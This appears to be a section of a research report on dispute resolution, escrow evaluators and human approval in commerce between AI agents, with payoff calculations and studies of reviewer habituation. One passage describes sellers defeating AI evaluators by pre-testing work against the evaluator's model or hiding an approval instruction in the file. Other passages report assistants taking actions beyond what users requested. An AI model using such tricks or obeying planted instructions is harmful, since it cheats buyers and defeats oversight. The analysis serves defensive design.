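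| | Seller delegates | Seller delivers by itself | Seller withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer delegates | 400, 200 | 1,000, −400 | 0, 0 |
| Buyer pays by itself | −600, 600 | 400, 200 | −600, 600 |
| Buyer withholds | 0, 0 | 1,000, −400 | 0, 0 |

A buyer that delegates to the mediator never does worse than one that withholds, and it gains 400 if the seller also delegates. The same is true of the seller, except that its gain is 200. Neither needs to estimate the other's honesty, because the mediator never pays or delivers for someone whose partner has not delegated.

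Monderer and Tennenholtz were mainly interested in arrangements that no group of players would want to abandon together. Delegation meets that condition here because no cell of the table is better for both sides than 400 and 200.

The mediator may still go unused, because neither side gains by delegating unless the other does too. This matters if delegating carries a fee. With a fee of 5, due even when the other side doesn't delegate, the buyer should delegate if there is at least a 1.25% chance that the seller will, and the seller should if there is at least a 2.5% chance that the buyer will. Both thresholds are low, but the chance will fall below them if the other side has never heard of the mediator.

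The harder problem is that the mediator must be able to act for both sides. It can swap a finished file for money, but it can't translate the manual, so the seller must spend 400 before there is anything to swap. The seller should therefore check that the buyer has delegated irrevocably before starting work. The table also applies only if the delivered translation is good. A dishonest seller could delegate, give the mediator 200 pages of nonsense, and receive 600.

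### What an evaluator is worth

Some systems for trade between AI agents already give evaluators a formal role. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, describes the Agent Commerce Protocol of the platform Virtuals. Two agents sign an agreement, the payment and the work go into escrow, and an evaluator agent decides whether the work meets the terms. A proposed Ethereum standard, ERC-8183, generalises this to jobs with a client, a provider and an evaluator.

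Suppose the buyer puts 600 into escrow and pays an evaluator 12 to judge the whole job. The evaluator wrongly rejects 10% of good work and wrongly passes 10% of worthless work. After a rejection, the buyer gets its money back and the seller keeps the file. If every dishonest seller submits worthless work, the deal is worth

0.55 × 0.9 × 400 − 0.45 × 0.1 × 600 − 12 = 159

to the buyer. This is almost the same as the 163 it could expect from paying in ten stages and inspecting each part itself. The break-even probability is about 0.17, well below the buyer's range of 0.4 to 0.7.

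The honest seller pays more for the evaluator than the buyer does, because the risk of going unpaid lowers its expected profit from 200 to 140.

The figure of 159 also rests on the pessimistic assumption that dishonest sellers submit rubbish. A seller that cared only about money would do the job, because it would earn 140 that way and only 60 by submitting rubbish. If all dishonest sellers reasoned this way, the deal would be worth 348 to the buyer. But if the evaluator passes every dishonest delivery, because it is corrupt or because sellers have learned to fool it, the value falls to 198 − 270 − 12 = −84, which is worse for the buyer than refusing the deal.

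A buyer that suspects the evaluator but isn't sure can estimate the chance that the evaluator passes everything dishonest. If the seller's honesty is 0.55, the deal is worthwhile as long as that chance is below about 65%. At 0.4, the limit is about 30%. The more the buyer doubts the seller, the less doubt about the evaluator it can accept, so a buyer with little trust in either should decline the deal.

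Who chooses the evaluator matters too. The buyer loses an average of 2.7 for each extra percentage point of bad work that passes and 2.2 for each extra point of good work that fails, so it slightly prefers a strict evaluator. But honest sellers also lose 3.3 for each extra point of good work that fails, which the buyer has no reason to consider.

An arbitrator with the same error rates can be cheaper. Suppose the buyer inspects the work at a cost of 5, recognises bad work reliably, and pays the arbitrator's fee of 12 only when it objects and the seller contests the objection. An honest seller dealing with an honest buyer then never goes to arbitration and earns its full 200, while the deal is worth about 183 to the buyer. If the buyer dishonestly rejects good work to avoid paying, the seller's expected profit drops back to 140, or less if it has to share the fee.

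### Bribery and collusion

An evaluator with a fee of 12 controls a payment of 600. A dishonest seller has a 10% chance of being paid for worthless work without a bribe, so it would gain by offering the evaluator up to 540 for a guaranteed pass. If the evaluator stayed honest only because exposure would end its future fees, it would need to expect at least 45 more jobs of the same size to turn down a bribe of 540.

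The buyer has a similar temptation if it can keep a copy of rejected work. A guaranteed rejection would give it the translation for free, so that rejection would also be worth 540 to it. Holding the file in escrow until the evaluator approves it removes this motive.

The evaluator can also post a bond, but someone then has to detect its cheating. Suppose a more reliable expert rechecks a random share of jobs for 100 each, and an evaluator caught cheating loses 2,700. Rechecking slightly more than one job in five is enough to deter the evaluator from taking any bribe the seller would pay. The rechecks add about 20 to the cost of each job, which reduces the buyer's value from 159 to 139. A larger bond would allow fewer rechecks, but fewer honest evaluators could afford it.

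The expert could also take bribes, and so could anyone added to check the expert. The chain of checkers usually ends with a party that has much more to lose than it could gain from any one deal, such as an institution that depends on its reputation.

The seller may own the evaluator, so collusion doesn't require a bribe. Where a new wallet costs almost nothing, the buyer may not be able to detect this. Letting both sides veto an evaluator helps, but a dishonest party can use its veto to delay. Drawing evaluators at random makes it harder to plant one. If the seller owns a tenth of a large pool, a panel of three has a corrupt majority only 2.8% of the time. But the seller could register enough evaluators to own half the pool, raising that to 50%. Requiring a deposit for each place in the pool makes this expensive.

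### Errors that evaluators share

Panels can also correct honest mistakes. GenLayer, a network that settles questions by a vote among AI models, relies on this. GenLayer's *Optimistic Democracy* cites Condorcet's jury theorem, which holds that a majority of independent judges is more likely to be right than any one of them, provided that each is right more often than not. The table applies the theorem to the example, assuming that each evaluator charges 12 and errs 10% of the time in each direction.

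| Who judges the work | Buyer's value | Honest seller's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 159 | 140 |
| Majority of three, independent errors | 170 | 183 |
| Majority of five, independent errors | 156 | 195 |
| Majority of three, half of each one's errors shared by all | 156 | 165 |
| One evaluator that passes every dishonest delivery | −84 | 140 |

If the evaluators' errors are independent, the buyer does best with three evaluators, while the seller would prefer five. When half of the errors come from a flaw that all three share, the buyer is better off with one evaluator, because the other two cost 24 and can't correct the shared errors.

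AI evaluators are likely to share flaws if they run the same model, or models that learned from similar data. GenLayer's validators, the computers that vote, therefore run different models. Only testing can show how far this makes their errors independent, since that can't be derived from the jury theorem.

The averages also understate the danger from a seller that looks for the flaw. If the seller can run the evaluator's model itself, it can test its work before submitting it. If each worthless version has a 10% chance of passing, a seller that tries 22 different versions has about a 90% chance of finding one that passes. The seller could also hide an instruction in the file that tells the model to approve the work. If either trick always fooled all three evaluators in the fourth row, the buyer's value would drop from 156 to about −99.

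Keeping the choice of model secret until the work arrives makes such preparation harder, but it also prevents an honest seller from checking its work against the same standard. A human reading a few random pages would immediately notice 200 pages of nonsense. But human review costs more and takes longer, so it is more useful as an occasional check than as a way to judge every part.

### The Legal Context Protocol

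An arbitrator has to establish what the parties agreed to before deciding whether one of them broke the agreement. Two agents may have settled their terms in seconds and kept different records. On 24 June 2026 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a century-old non-profit that administers private arbitration, launched an open standard for this problem with the technology company Integra Ledger.

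The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes how a buyer and seller can prove which terms they agreed to. Before paying, the buyer's agent retrieves the seller's terms and computes their *fingerprint*, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. If this matches the fingerprint quoted for the deal, the agent pays, and the payment record includes the fingerprint. Each side keeps a copy of the terms. If the seller later claims that the contract never required the numbers to match the original manual, the buyer can show that it did by computing the fingerprint of its own copy and comparing it with the one in the payment record.

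The protocol doesn't withhold payment or judge the work. The American Arbitration Association says the protocol makes an agreement provable rather than enforceable.

Parties can use the Legal Context Protocol without choosing an arbitrator. *The Standard*, a draft of the core specification, requires a service to publish only one file with one required field. The fields for disputes are in an advisory part, *Level 4*, where the parties can name the dispute rules, the jurisdiction and a contact, and add a fingerprint of the arbitration clause so that an agent can check its wording. A buyer's agent should look for these fields, since terms that meet the standard may still leave it without a forum for disputes.

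The same draft recommends checking the work before or around the time of payment when transactions are small and numerous, because a dispute afterwards would cost more than it recovers. It reserves escrow for commitments valuable enough to justify holding the money. By that reasoning, arbitration makes little sense for the millions of few-cent payments agents make today, but it might be reasonable for the 600 job.

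Some disputes would remain even with a perfect record. The Legal Context Protocol warns that a digital signature shows that an agent's key signed the terms but does not establish that the agent had authority to sign. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026), a company's proposal for handling disputes between agents, starts from the related problem that a valid cryptographic proof of a transaction does not show that the work satisfied the contract. A seller could prove that it delivered ten files on time even if all ten were badly translated.

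The AAA also uses AI in its own cases. *AI Arbitration* (Gorer, 2026) describes a tool that summarises the case and drafts an award for review, designed at first for construction disputes decided on documents alone. *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that human arbitrators still make the final decision. How much automation federal arbitration law permits is unsettled. An award that a court might refuse to enforce would be of little use to the buyer, so a slower human decision has some value here beyond its accuracy.

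### Internet Court

Internet Court goes further and lets AI models decide disputes. The Sociable (2026), which discloses a commercial connection to the project, reports that 27 companies led by the GenLayer Foundation launched it on 10 July 2026. The court links existing standards for identity, negotiation, payment and escrow to a jury of AI models, so two agents can resolve a dispute without a human.

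Heurist's *internetcourt* (2026) is a copy of the system's instructions for agents from March, four months before the launch. At that time the system ran on a test network with mock money. Under these instructions, one agent creates an agreement that contains a deposit, a claim for the jury to judge, guidelines for judging it and rules on evidence. The other agent accepts. After the work is done, each side can propose an outcome, and if the proposals match, the matter ends. Otherwise either side can raise a dispute, both submit evidence, and the jury decides for one of them or finds the evidence insufficient.

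If the evidence is insufficient, the deposit goes to the agent that created the agreement. The instructions suggest telling the jury to lean towards this verdict in ambiguous cases. The stated reason is that neither party then prevails, but the creator gets all the money. If the buyer creates the agreement and deposits 600, an honest seller bears the cost of every unclear case. Against a buyer that disputes everything, the seller would lose money on average once the jury found the evidence insufficient in more than a third of cases, even if it made no other mistakes.

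The roles in the sample agreement add to the confusion. The agent that creates the agreement deposits the money and then has to show that the work meets the specification, so the deposit is a seller's bond. A buyer that copied the sample and deposited its payment would get the money back if, and only if, the work was good. For ordinary escrow, the buyer would have to reverse the claim and ask the jury whether the translation fails the agreed tests.

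The evidence is plain text, without files or links, and the sample limits each side to 10,000 characters. At 2,000 characters a page, one twenty-page part of the manual would be 40,000 characters long. Unless the parties set a higher limit, the jury would judge their descriptions of the translation and perhaps a few extracts.

A party that thinks the jury was wrong can appeal within a set period. GenLayer's *Appeals Process* requires a bond, and additional validators join the original group to reassess the case. A party that would gain 60 by winning the appeal and forfeit a bond of 20 by losing it should appeal only if its chance of winning is above one in four.

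Internet Court also connects to Kleros, an older online scheme with human jurors. *Decentralised Justice* (Kyriakides, Manolova and Zacharopoulos, 2026) presents Kleros as an example of justice without a central court. Kleros draws its jurors at random from people who have put up a deposit, and those who vote against the majority lose part of it. This discourages careless voting, but it rewards agreement rather than accuracy, so a juror who notices something the others missed has a financial reason to keep quiet.

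### Announcements and use

Neither launch came with evidence that agents use these systems to settle real disputes. *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (Cejvan, 2026) reproduces the AAA's press release, which lists 17 founding contributors, including Google and IBM, and consists largely of their endorsements. The release gives no number of agreements or cases. The $15 trillion it cites is a Gartner forecast of the business purchases that agents will handle by 2028. Ling and colleagues could trace at most $20.3 million in independent agent payments on Base over about ten months.

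The evidence for Internet Court is equally thin. The Sociable names one agent already at work, Osobot, which writes code and judges hackathons using the wallet company MetaMask's tools for delegating authority. This example involves delegation but no dispute. Heurist's listing of the March version showed four installations.

Evaluators have a slightly longer record. Mao and colleagues report that the system with evaluator agents runs only on Virtuals, and that ERC-8183 is still a draft with limited use. Its proposers wrote it partly because they had counted more than $3 million in transactions between agents on Virtuals without any escrow or verification, a figure nobody has audited.

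*When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, from the American Arbitration Association (AAA), summarises a paper by the AAA's president, Bridget McCormack, and the law professor David Hoffman, which argues that the market is unlikely to supply the missing legal infrastructure by itself. The AAA sells dispute resolution, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Companies did produce two competing standards within about two weeks of each other, so the supply of standards isn't the bottleneck. A buyer choosing between them would want to know how often their verdicts are right, how often losers pay, and what a case costs, but no figures on these are public yet.

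## Handing the decision to a human

The buyer's agent can ask its own principal instead of relying on an outside evaluator or arbitrator. *Escalation* means passing a decision from an agent to a human with authority over it. The human may know things the agent doesn't, such as how much the buyer can afford to lose, but is slow and has other work.

### How an escalation runs

The simplest trigger is an amount. The agent might pay up to 100 by itself and ask about anything larger. A seller that wants 600 in advance could then ask for six payments of 100, so the limit should apply to the buyer's total exposure to one principal. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) suggest requiring the principal's explicit approval before an agent commits to an irreversible or high-value transaction. They would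 also send a human any cases that are new or that the agent is unsure about, and let automatic rules handle low-value, reversible ones.

The human then needs to see what approval would do. For the translation job, the request would need to show who the seller's principal is, the 600 at risk, the evidence behind the range of 0.4 to 0.7, and the alternatives, such as paying in ten stages. Many current requests show much less. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), approval prompts display commands rather than their effects on the user's files. A request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run. Uninformative requests contributed to 31 of the 290 reports in that study, and users letting the agent do everything without asking contributed to 80.

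A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary can add little, because the agent has already used the evidence in it to reach its estimate. Samples of the seller's earlier work, or a past customer to call, would be more useful.

While the agent waits, it can collect more evidence and ask the seller to hold the offer, but it shouldn't pay or disclose anything new. It should also recheck its authority before it acts. Reid and colleagues give the example of a purchasing agent with permission to spend $20,000. During several days of negotiation, its principal notices a mistake and cuts the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal the principal no longer allows. For the same reason, an approval should name the seller, the price and the job, and should expire.

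### If no answer comes

Suppose five parts of the job have passed and the seller asks for the other 300 at once. If the agent escalates and nobody replies, it needs a default, which the principal should choose in advance.

| Default | Most the buyer can newly lose on payments | Cost if the seller is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Stop: order nothing until someone answers | 0 | Delay, and the seller may leave |
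| Continue at the present stage: order one more part for 60 | 65, including the overhead | None, unless the seller insists on the 300 |
| Cancel: end the deal | 0 | The buyer loses a gain of 175 and the seller a profit of 100 |

Continuing is usually best if the seller has only asked for more trust. If the next part has a 91% chance of arriving, as in the earlier calculation with frequent imitation, ordering it is worth about 26 to the buyer. But if the agent escalated because a part looked suspicious, the chance may be below 65%, in which case the buyer should stop. Cancelling makes sense when waiting is dangerous, for example because the seller could still access customer data after payments stop.

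Treating silence as approval of the full 300 would be much worse, since a dishonest seller could ask when nobody is likely to answer, such as on a Friday evening. If the first person doesn't answer, the agent should try a named deputy. If there is still no answer after a fixed time, it should cancel rather than stay stopped.

### When a review pays

Return to the seller that wants the whole 600 before it starts. Suppose a review costs 30, and the reviewer correctly classifies 90% of honest sellers and 90% of dishonest ones. The buyer prepays only if the reviewer approves. With p as the chance that the seller is honest, the deal is worth

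p × 0.9 × 400 − (1 − p) × 0.1 × 600 − 30 = 420p − 90.

The expected value of a review is 420p − 90, which is 141 at the best estimate of p = 0.55, compared with −50 for prepaying without a review. Review beats refusal when 420p − 90 is above 0, so p must be above about 0.21. It beats full prepayment when 420p − 90 is above 1,000p − 600, so p must be below about 0.88. The buyer's whole range of 0.4 to 0.7 lies between these limits, so the assessment is enough to justify asking for a review, though not to decide whether to prepay.

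C. K. Chow published a rule of this kind in 1970 for machines that recognise patterns, such as printed characters. The machine can name the pattern or reject the case, which might mean passing it to a person. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and t for a rejection, the machine should reject whenever its most likely answer has a probability below 1 − t. With two possible answers, it rejects when both probabilities are between t and 1 − t.

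Refusing an honest seller costs the buyer 400, and prepaying a dishonest one costs 600. Asking the reviewer costs 30. If the reviewer were always right, the buyer should ask whenever p, the probability that the seller is honest, is between 30/400 and 1 − 30/600, or 0.075 and 0.95. The real reviewer's mistakes narrow this range to 0.21–0.88. When p is 0.55, they add 49 on average to the cost of asking, for a total of 79.

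The band comes from comparing review only with refusing and prepaying. Ten equal stages are worth 415p − 65 if dishonest sellers default at once. This beats review at every value of p, but never by more than 25. Review is more useful when staging fails. If the parts are worthless until all ten are in place, a patient cheat reduces the value of the ten-stage deal to −100, but the reviewed prepayment is still worth 141.

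Small commitments don't justify a review either. At 0.55, the benefit before the fee is 28.5% of the amount prepaid, so a fee of 30 is worth paying only when the prepayment exceeds about 105. Asking a human to approve each payment of 60 would cost more than it saved.

If a reviewer has time for only some of the cases in the band, the agent should send those where honesty is closest to 0.6. Review improves on the buyer's next-best choice by 162 there, but by only about 15 at 0.25 and 17 at 0.85.

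### Approval by habit

A reviewer who is right 90% of the time in the morning may be less accurate by the afternoon. Tired reviewers may make more mistakes of both kinds, or they may start approving requests without reading them. The table shows how each change affects the deal, assuming a review still costs 30.

| Reviewer | Buyer's value at 0.55 | Review is the best of the three choices between |
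|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | 141 | 0.21 and 0.88 |
| Right 80% of the time | 92 | 0.34 and 0.80 |
| Right 70% of the time | 43 | 0.46 and 0.72 |
| Right 90% of the time, but approves half of requests unread | 31 | 0.51 and 0.83 |
| Right 90% of the time, but approves four in five unread | −36 | 0.59 and 0.67 |

Habitual approval mainly raises the lowest p at which asking the reviewer is worthwhile, because it lets dishonest sellers through. It does the most harm when the seller's honesty is in doubt, which is when the buyer most needs the review. If the reviewer approves more than about 84% of requests without reading them, asking isn't worthwhile at any value of p.

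Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about AI agents' permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and one complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Because these habits are self-reported, the true share of careless approval is probably higher. However, 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

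Records of behaviour support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission prompts, which could be right if 97% of the prompts are harmless. A better test gives people requests that are known to be dangerous. In one such test, reported by the blog Hyrax, testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier caught 89%. Anthropic published its comparison of human and automatic review to support making automatic review the default, so an independent test would be useful.

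If the buyer's reviewer caught only 13.6% of dishonest sellers and approved every honest one, review would be worth its cost only between 0.60 and 0.63. At 5%, it would never be worthwhile, because it would save less than the 30 it costs.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects over seven months in 2025. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments per review fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenths. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

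Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they didn't measure the code's quality directly, and the agents may have improved. The fall in comments is also weaker evidence than it seems, because reviewers who approve code have less to object to and would comment less even if they read just as carefully.

### Fewer questions

Asking people for approval less often might keep them from approving out of habit. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on every action. A second group saw only the ten actions that an AI model had flagged, including all seven that exceeded the request. The third group first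 set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

People who decided on every action approved 40% of the unrequested ones. Those who saw only the flagged actions approved 46% of the unrequested ones, so the shorter list didn't make them stricter. The third group wrote rules, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140, and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Writing the rules may have made them feel protected. Yan added people to this group after the random assignment, which makes the comparison less reliable.

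Some of these approvals were probably not mistakes. Nearly nine in ten people in the first group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which is harmless and perhaps welcome. The group approved the other actions 32% of the time. But a third of the group also let the assistant read private messages unrelated to the task.

As a rough guide to the ten-part job, suppose a reviewer made the same errors as Yan's first group, approving 94% of honest sellers and 40% of dishonest ones. The deal would be worth 68 at a 0.55 probability that the seller is honest, and review would be worthwhile at probabilities between 0.44 and 0.86. The buyer's range starts lower, at 0.4, so the buyer could no longer tell from the assessment whether to ask for review.

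Asking a human larger questions may help more than just asking fewer. Hyrax reports that the Claude Code users who approve nearly every prompt reject 39% of the agent's plans. A plan gives people more to disagree with, so the higher rejection rate doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully. Still, one question about whether to hire this seller, and on what terms, is easier to take seriously than ten questions about payments of 60.

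Reid and colleagues propose setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the system slows down, pauses less important agents or brings in more reviewers. They also suggest planting known failures among the requests to see how many the reviewers catch. The buyer could use this test to measure the reviewer accuracy on which the band depends. If a reviewer approved eight of twenty invented dishonest sellers, the buyer would know not to assume 90% accuracy.

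### Losses that people do not notice

A reviewer can stop a bad deal only if they recognise it. In Project Deal, a market where Claude models made 186 deals for 69 employees, Anthropic tested whether people could tell afterwards that their agent had done worse for them. In two of the market's four versions, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker model, Haiku, instead of Opus. Opus users completed about two more deals on average and got better prices.

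Participants ranked the four sets of purchases and sales before they learned which model had represented them. Anthropic found that 17 of the 28 participants who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other preferred their Opus results, while 11 preferred their Haiku results. This split could easily be due to chance. Fairness ratings were almost identical, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale, and satisfaction was about the same.

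The ranking came from only 28 people, so it doesn't show that nobody noticed. The true share who would prefer the Opus results could be between about 40% and nearly 80%. But these people saw all four outcomes, whereas a real customer would see only one and couldn't tell what a different agent would have got.

Approval before each deal would have caught other errors. One participant's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned, which he would surely have refused. People notice a purchase they don't want more easily than a price that is slightly too high. To help them spot a high price, the agent would have to show what similar jobs had cost elsewhere. Instructions given in advance were no substitute for approval, since participants who told their agents to bargain hard didn't get significantly better prices.

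### Approval and cancellation at human speed

Waiting for a human can lose the deal. In the code reviews Yu and colleagues studied, the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours in people's earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in their later ones. If 2% of sellers withdrew their offer each hour, the reviewed prepayment would be worth about 128 after a wait of 3.9 hours and about 100 after 13.5. Honest sellers with other customers would probably leave first, which would reduce the value further. The manager at Hambros had half an hour to send £200,000, which is less than either of these review times.

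A cancellation period avoids this delay by letting the agent agree at once and giving the principal time to withdraw. Reid and colleagues suggest such periods for high-value commitments, but note that they work only at human speed. A related measure, the clearance period, delays when the deal takes effect. If the buyer's reviewer took as long as the later code reviews did, a twelve-hour period would end before most answers came.

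When a deal can only be cancelled, silence also counts as acceptance, so an inattentive principal is bound by deals that would have lapsed if they had needed approval. This makes cancellation risky for anyone whose agent trades quickly. An agent that closed one deal a minute would make 1,440 in a day, while a person who spent five minutes on each could check 96 in eight hours.

A cancellation period puts part of the burden on the seller. If the seller starts work immediately, it may lose what it has spent if the buyer cancels. If it waits, both sides lose the time that the agents saved. The payment should also stay in escrow until the period ends.

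### Private information

The reviewer may be unable to decide well without information that the buyer or seller would rather keep private. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 62% of respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. Escalation creates a similar problem because the agent may have to pass data it holds to a human, who may work for another department or an outside firm.

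The agent can limit the exposure of private information by sending the reviewer only what bears on the decision. A reviewer judging a translator needs to see sample pages and the terms, but not the buyer's customer list. Reid and colleagues describe two techniques for exchanges between organisations that would also help. One replaces names and account numbers with placeholders, and a separate program restores them only for recipients with permission. The other lets a party prove a claim, such as having enough money, without revealing its bank balance.

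Asking a human can also give the seller information. If the agent says it needs approval for anything above 500, a dishonest seller will ask for 499. A long pause may reveal that the buyer has doubts, or that nobody is watching at weekends. The agent should therefore say only that it needs more time, and sometimes pause before small deals too.

### Who answers for the decision

If the reviewer approves and the seller then disappears with the 600, the operator can blame the reviewer, who can blame the agent's summary. Reid and colleagues recommend deciding in advance who is accountable, for example the system's owner or the person with authority to approve. The records must show which agent acted and for whom, and they can't if several agents share one account. The reviewer needs the power to stop the agent and withdraw its access, or they will be blamed for events they can't control.

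How an organisation assigns blame affects its reviewers' decisions. A reviewer who is blamed only for defaults will refuse too often, because nobody sees the good work that a rejected seller would have done. Suppose such a reviewer approves 60% of honest sellers and 2% of dishonest ones. The buyer loses almost nothing to dishonest sellers, but the deal is worth only 97 instead of 141, and honest sellers lose four jobs in ten. By contrast, a reviewer who is blamed only for delays may approve everything.

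An operator that escapes liability whenever a human has approved will want its agent to ask about everything, which tires the reviewer and makes each approval less reliable. The buyer can weaken this incentive by keeping the operator liable for misleading summaries and by charging it for unnecessary requests. The charge has to be small, because if it is too high, the agent will stop asking even when it should ask.

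## Comparative tests with AI agents

Most experiments test one arrangement at a time, so they don't show which one a buyer should choose. In 2026 two research groups each ran the same language models under several arrangements in turn. Both found that mediators worked well and public reputations worked poorly, but their results for contracts differed.

### The same games under four arrangements

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models played for points rather than real money, and each had instructions to maximise its own total.

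One of the four games resembles the buyer's problem. Player 1 has already entrusted $1 to player 2 and decides whether to entrust another $4. Player 2's business turns each dollar into four. Without seeing player 1's choice, player 2 decides whether to share the proceeds equally or keep them. The table gives the points, with player 1's first.

| | Player 2 shares | Player 2 keeps everything |
|---|---|---|
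| Player 1 invests the $4 | 10, 10 | 0, 20 |
| Player 1 holds back | 6, 2 | 4, 4 |

Player 2 always earns more by keeping everything. If player 1 expects this, it will hold back, so each ends with 4 points instead of 10. The second game was the prisoner's dilemma, and the third was a public goods game in which each of three players does best by letting the others contribute. In the last game, the traveler's dilemma, each of two sellers gains by slightly undercutting the other, until both charge the minimum price.

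Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and could see the last three rounds. This gives player 2 a reason to share. Keeping everything earns it 20 points once, and then 4 a round if player 1 stops investing, while sharing earns it 10 a round. Sharing therefore earns at least as much on average if the chance of another round is at least 62.5%. Under reputation, players met new partners each round and saw those partners' records.

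For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a rule and the players voted on which to use. A contract was a set of payments between players that depended on their actions. In the trust game, for example, player 2 could agree to pay 11 points to player 1 whenever player 2 kept everything. Player 2 would then do better by sharing, regardless of what player 1 did, so player 1 could safely invest.

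The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the players achieved. On this scale, 0% is their average payoff if everyone defects and 100% is their average payoff if everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, single encounter | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition with the same partner | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
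| Reputation, short record | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Reputation, long record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

With no arrangement, the newer models defected almost every time. Contracts did best overall, but nearly all of their lead over mediation came from the public goods game. Across the other three games, contracts averaged 78% and mediation 77%.

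Repetition had the highest average payoff in the trust game, but that payoff doesn't show how often player 2 shared. The pair earns 20 points in total if player 1 invests, whether or not player 2 shares, and 8 if player 1 holds back. The average therefore shows only that player 1 invested about nine times in ten. The joint earnings in Kartal's student experiments had a similar flaw.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of the four arrangements can support full cooperation among rational players. Where the game repeats, this requires a high enough chance of another round. Universal defection is also stable under each arrangement, so game theory did not predict the differences seen in the tests. The arrangements differ in how reliably these particular models reach full cooperation.

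Weak models caused much of the shortfall. GPT-4o sometimes recognised the best action and still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the population reached 99% or 100% of the possible gain, but without any arrangement it fell to 2%. The fairness ratings in Anthropic's employee market suggest that real users may not switch so readily.

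Contracts could also leave one side worse off than no deal. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude's result varied greatly across the three repetitions, so a few bad contracts may explain its low average. A buyer's agent should still check what it would pay under each outcome before it accepts a contract.

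CoopEval gave every model the same selfish instructions, and a program carried out the mediators' rules and the contracts' payments without error, so it did not test what happens when integrity is in doubt. The results show which arrangements make selfish agents cooperate, but not how well those arrangements protect an agent from a hidden cheat that doesn't respond to incentives.

### When partners change

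Cooperation based on repeated play fell when players changed partners. They achieved 59% of the possible gain with a fixed partner, 32% when they changed partners and saw a short record of each, and 23% when they changed partners and saw a longer record. Fake ratings cannot explain this fall because the records were accurate, unlike those Xiong and colleagues found in the public registries of agents.

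Part of the problem was that many models defected before anyone had a record. In the first round of the public goods and traveler's games, all except the two Gemini versions defected 50% to 100% of the time. Those defections appeared in the records, and when a partner had defected in the previous round, the models defected against it 80% to 100% of the time, which gave them bad records too.

A longer record, which also shows how the partner's earlier partners behaved, should help players tell a cheat from an honest player that had punished a cheat. But the models cooperated less when they had it. In further tests of the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated more when they saw two past rounds than when they saw three or four. The models may be bad at using a long history, which is another reason for a buyer to calculate its estimate of a seller outside the language model.

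The models also did worse when further rounds were more likely, although theory predicts that a selfish player will become more cooperative. With the short record, they achieved 54% of the possible gain in the prisoner's dilemma when the chance of another round was 70%, but only 32% when it was 90%. A buyer therefore cannot assume that the prospect of future work will motivate an AI seller as much as theory predicts, at least when the seller deals with a different partner each time.

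### Mediators and contracts in a marketplace

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested eight conditions in a simulated market that ran for 200 rounds. The market's 18 honest agents all used the model DeepSeek-V3. They were "honest" only in the sense that the researchers had not programmed them to cheat, since they were told to maximise their own utility.

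Each agent could produce one of three goods, at a cost of 1 per unit, and gained 3 for each unit it consumed of the other two, so agents had to barter to gain anything. An agent could accept an offer, reject it, or take the other side's goods without delivering its own. Each agent traded with a fixed group of seven to nine neighbours, remembered past dealings, and could send messages privately or to everyone.

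Ng and Shen also planted agents that always defaulted. They added four in round 51, four more in round 101 and eight in round 151, after which these cheats made up 16 of the 34 agents. The honest agents had to discover which newcomers were cheats, so integrity was uncertain here, unlike in CoopEval. But these cheats were easier to detect than ones that first behave well to gain trust. The table gives an honest agent's average total utility, which was simulated and had no cash value.

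| Arrangement | Total utility | Compared with messages only |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 1,556 | +29% |
| Cutting and adding trade links | 1,352 | +12% |
| Automatic fines and suspensions | 1,288 | +7% |
| Messages only | 1,209 | – |
| Contracts | 1,130 | −7% |
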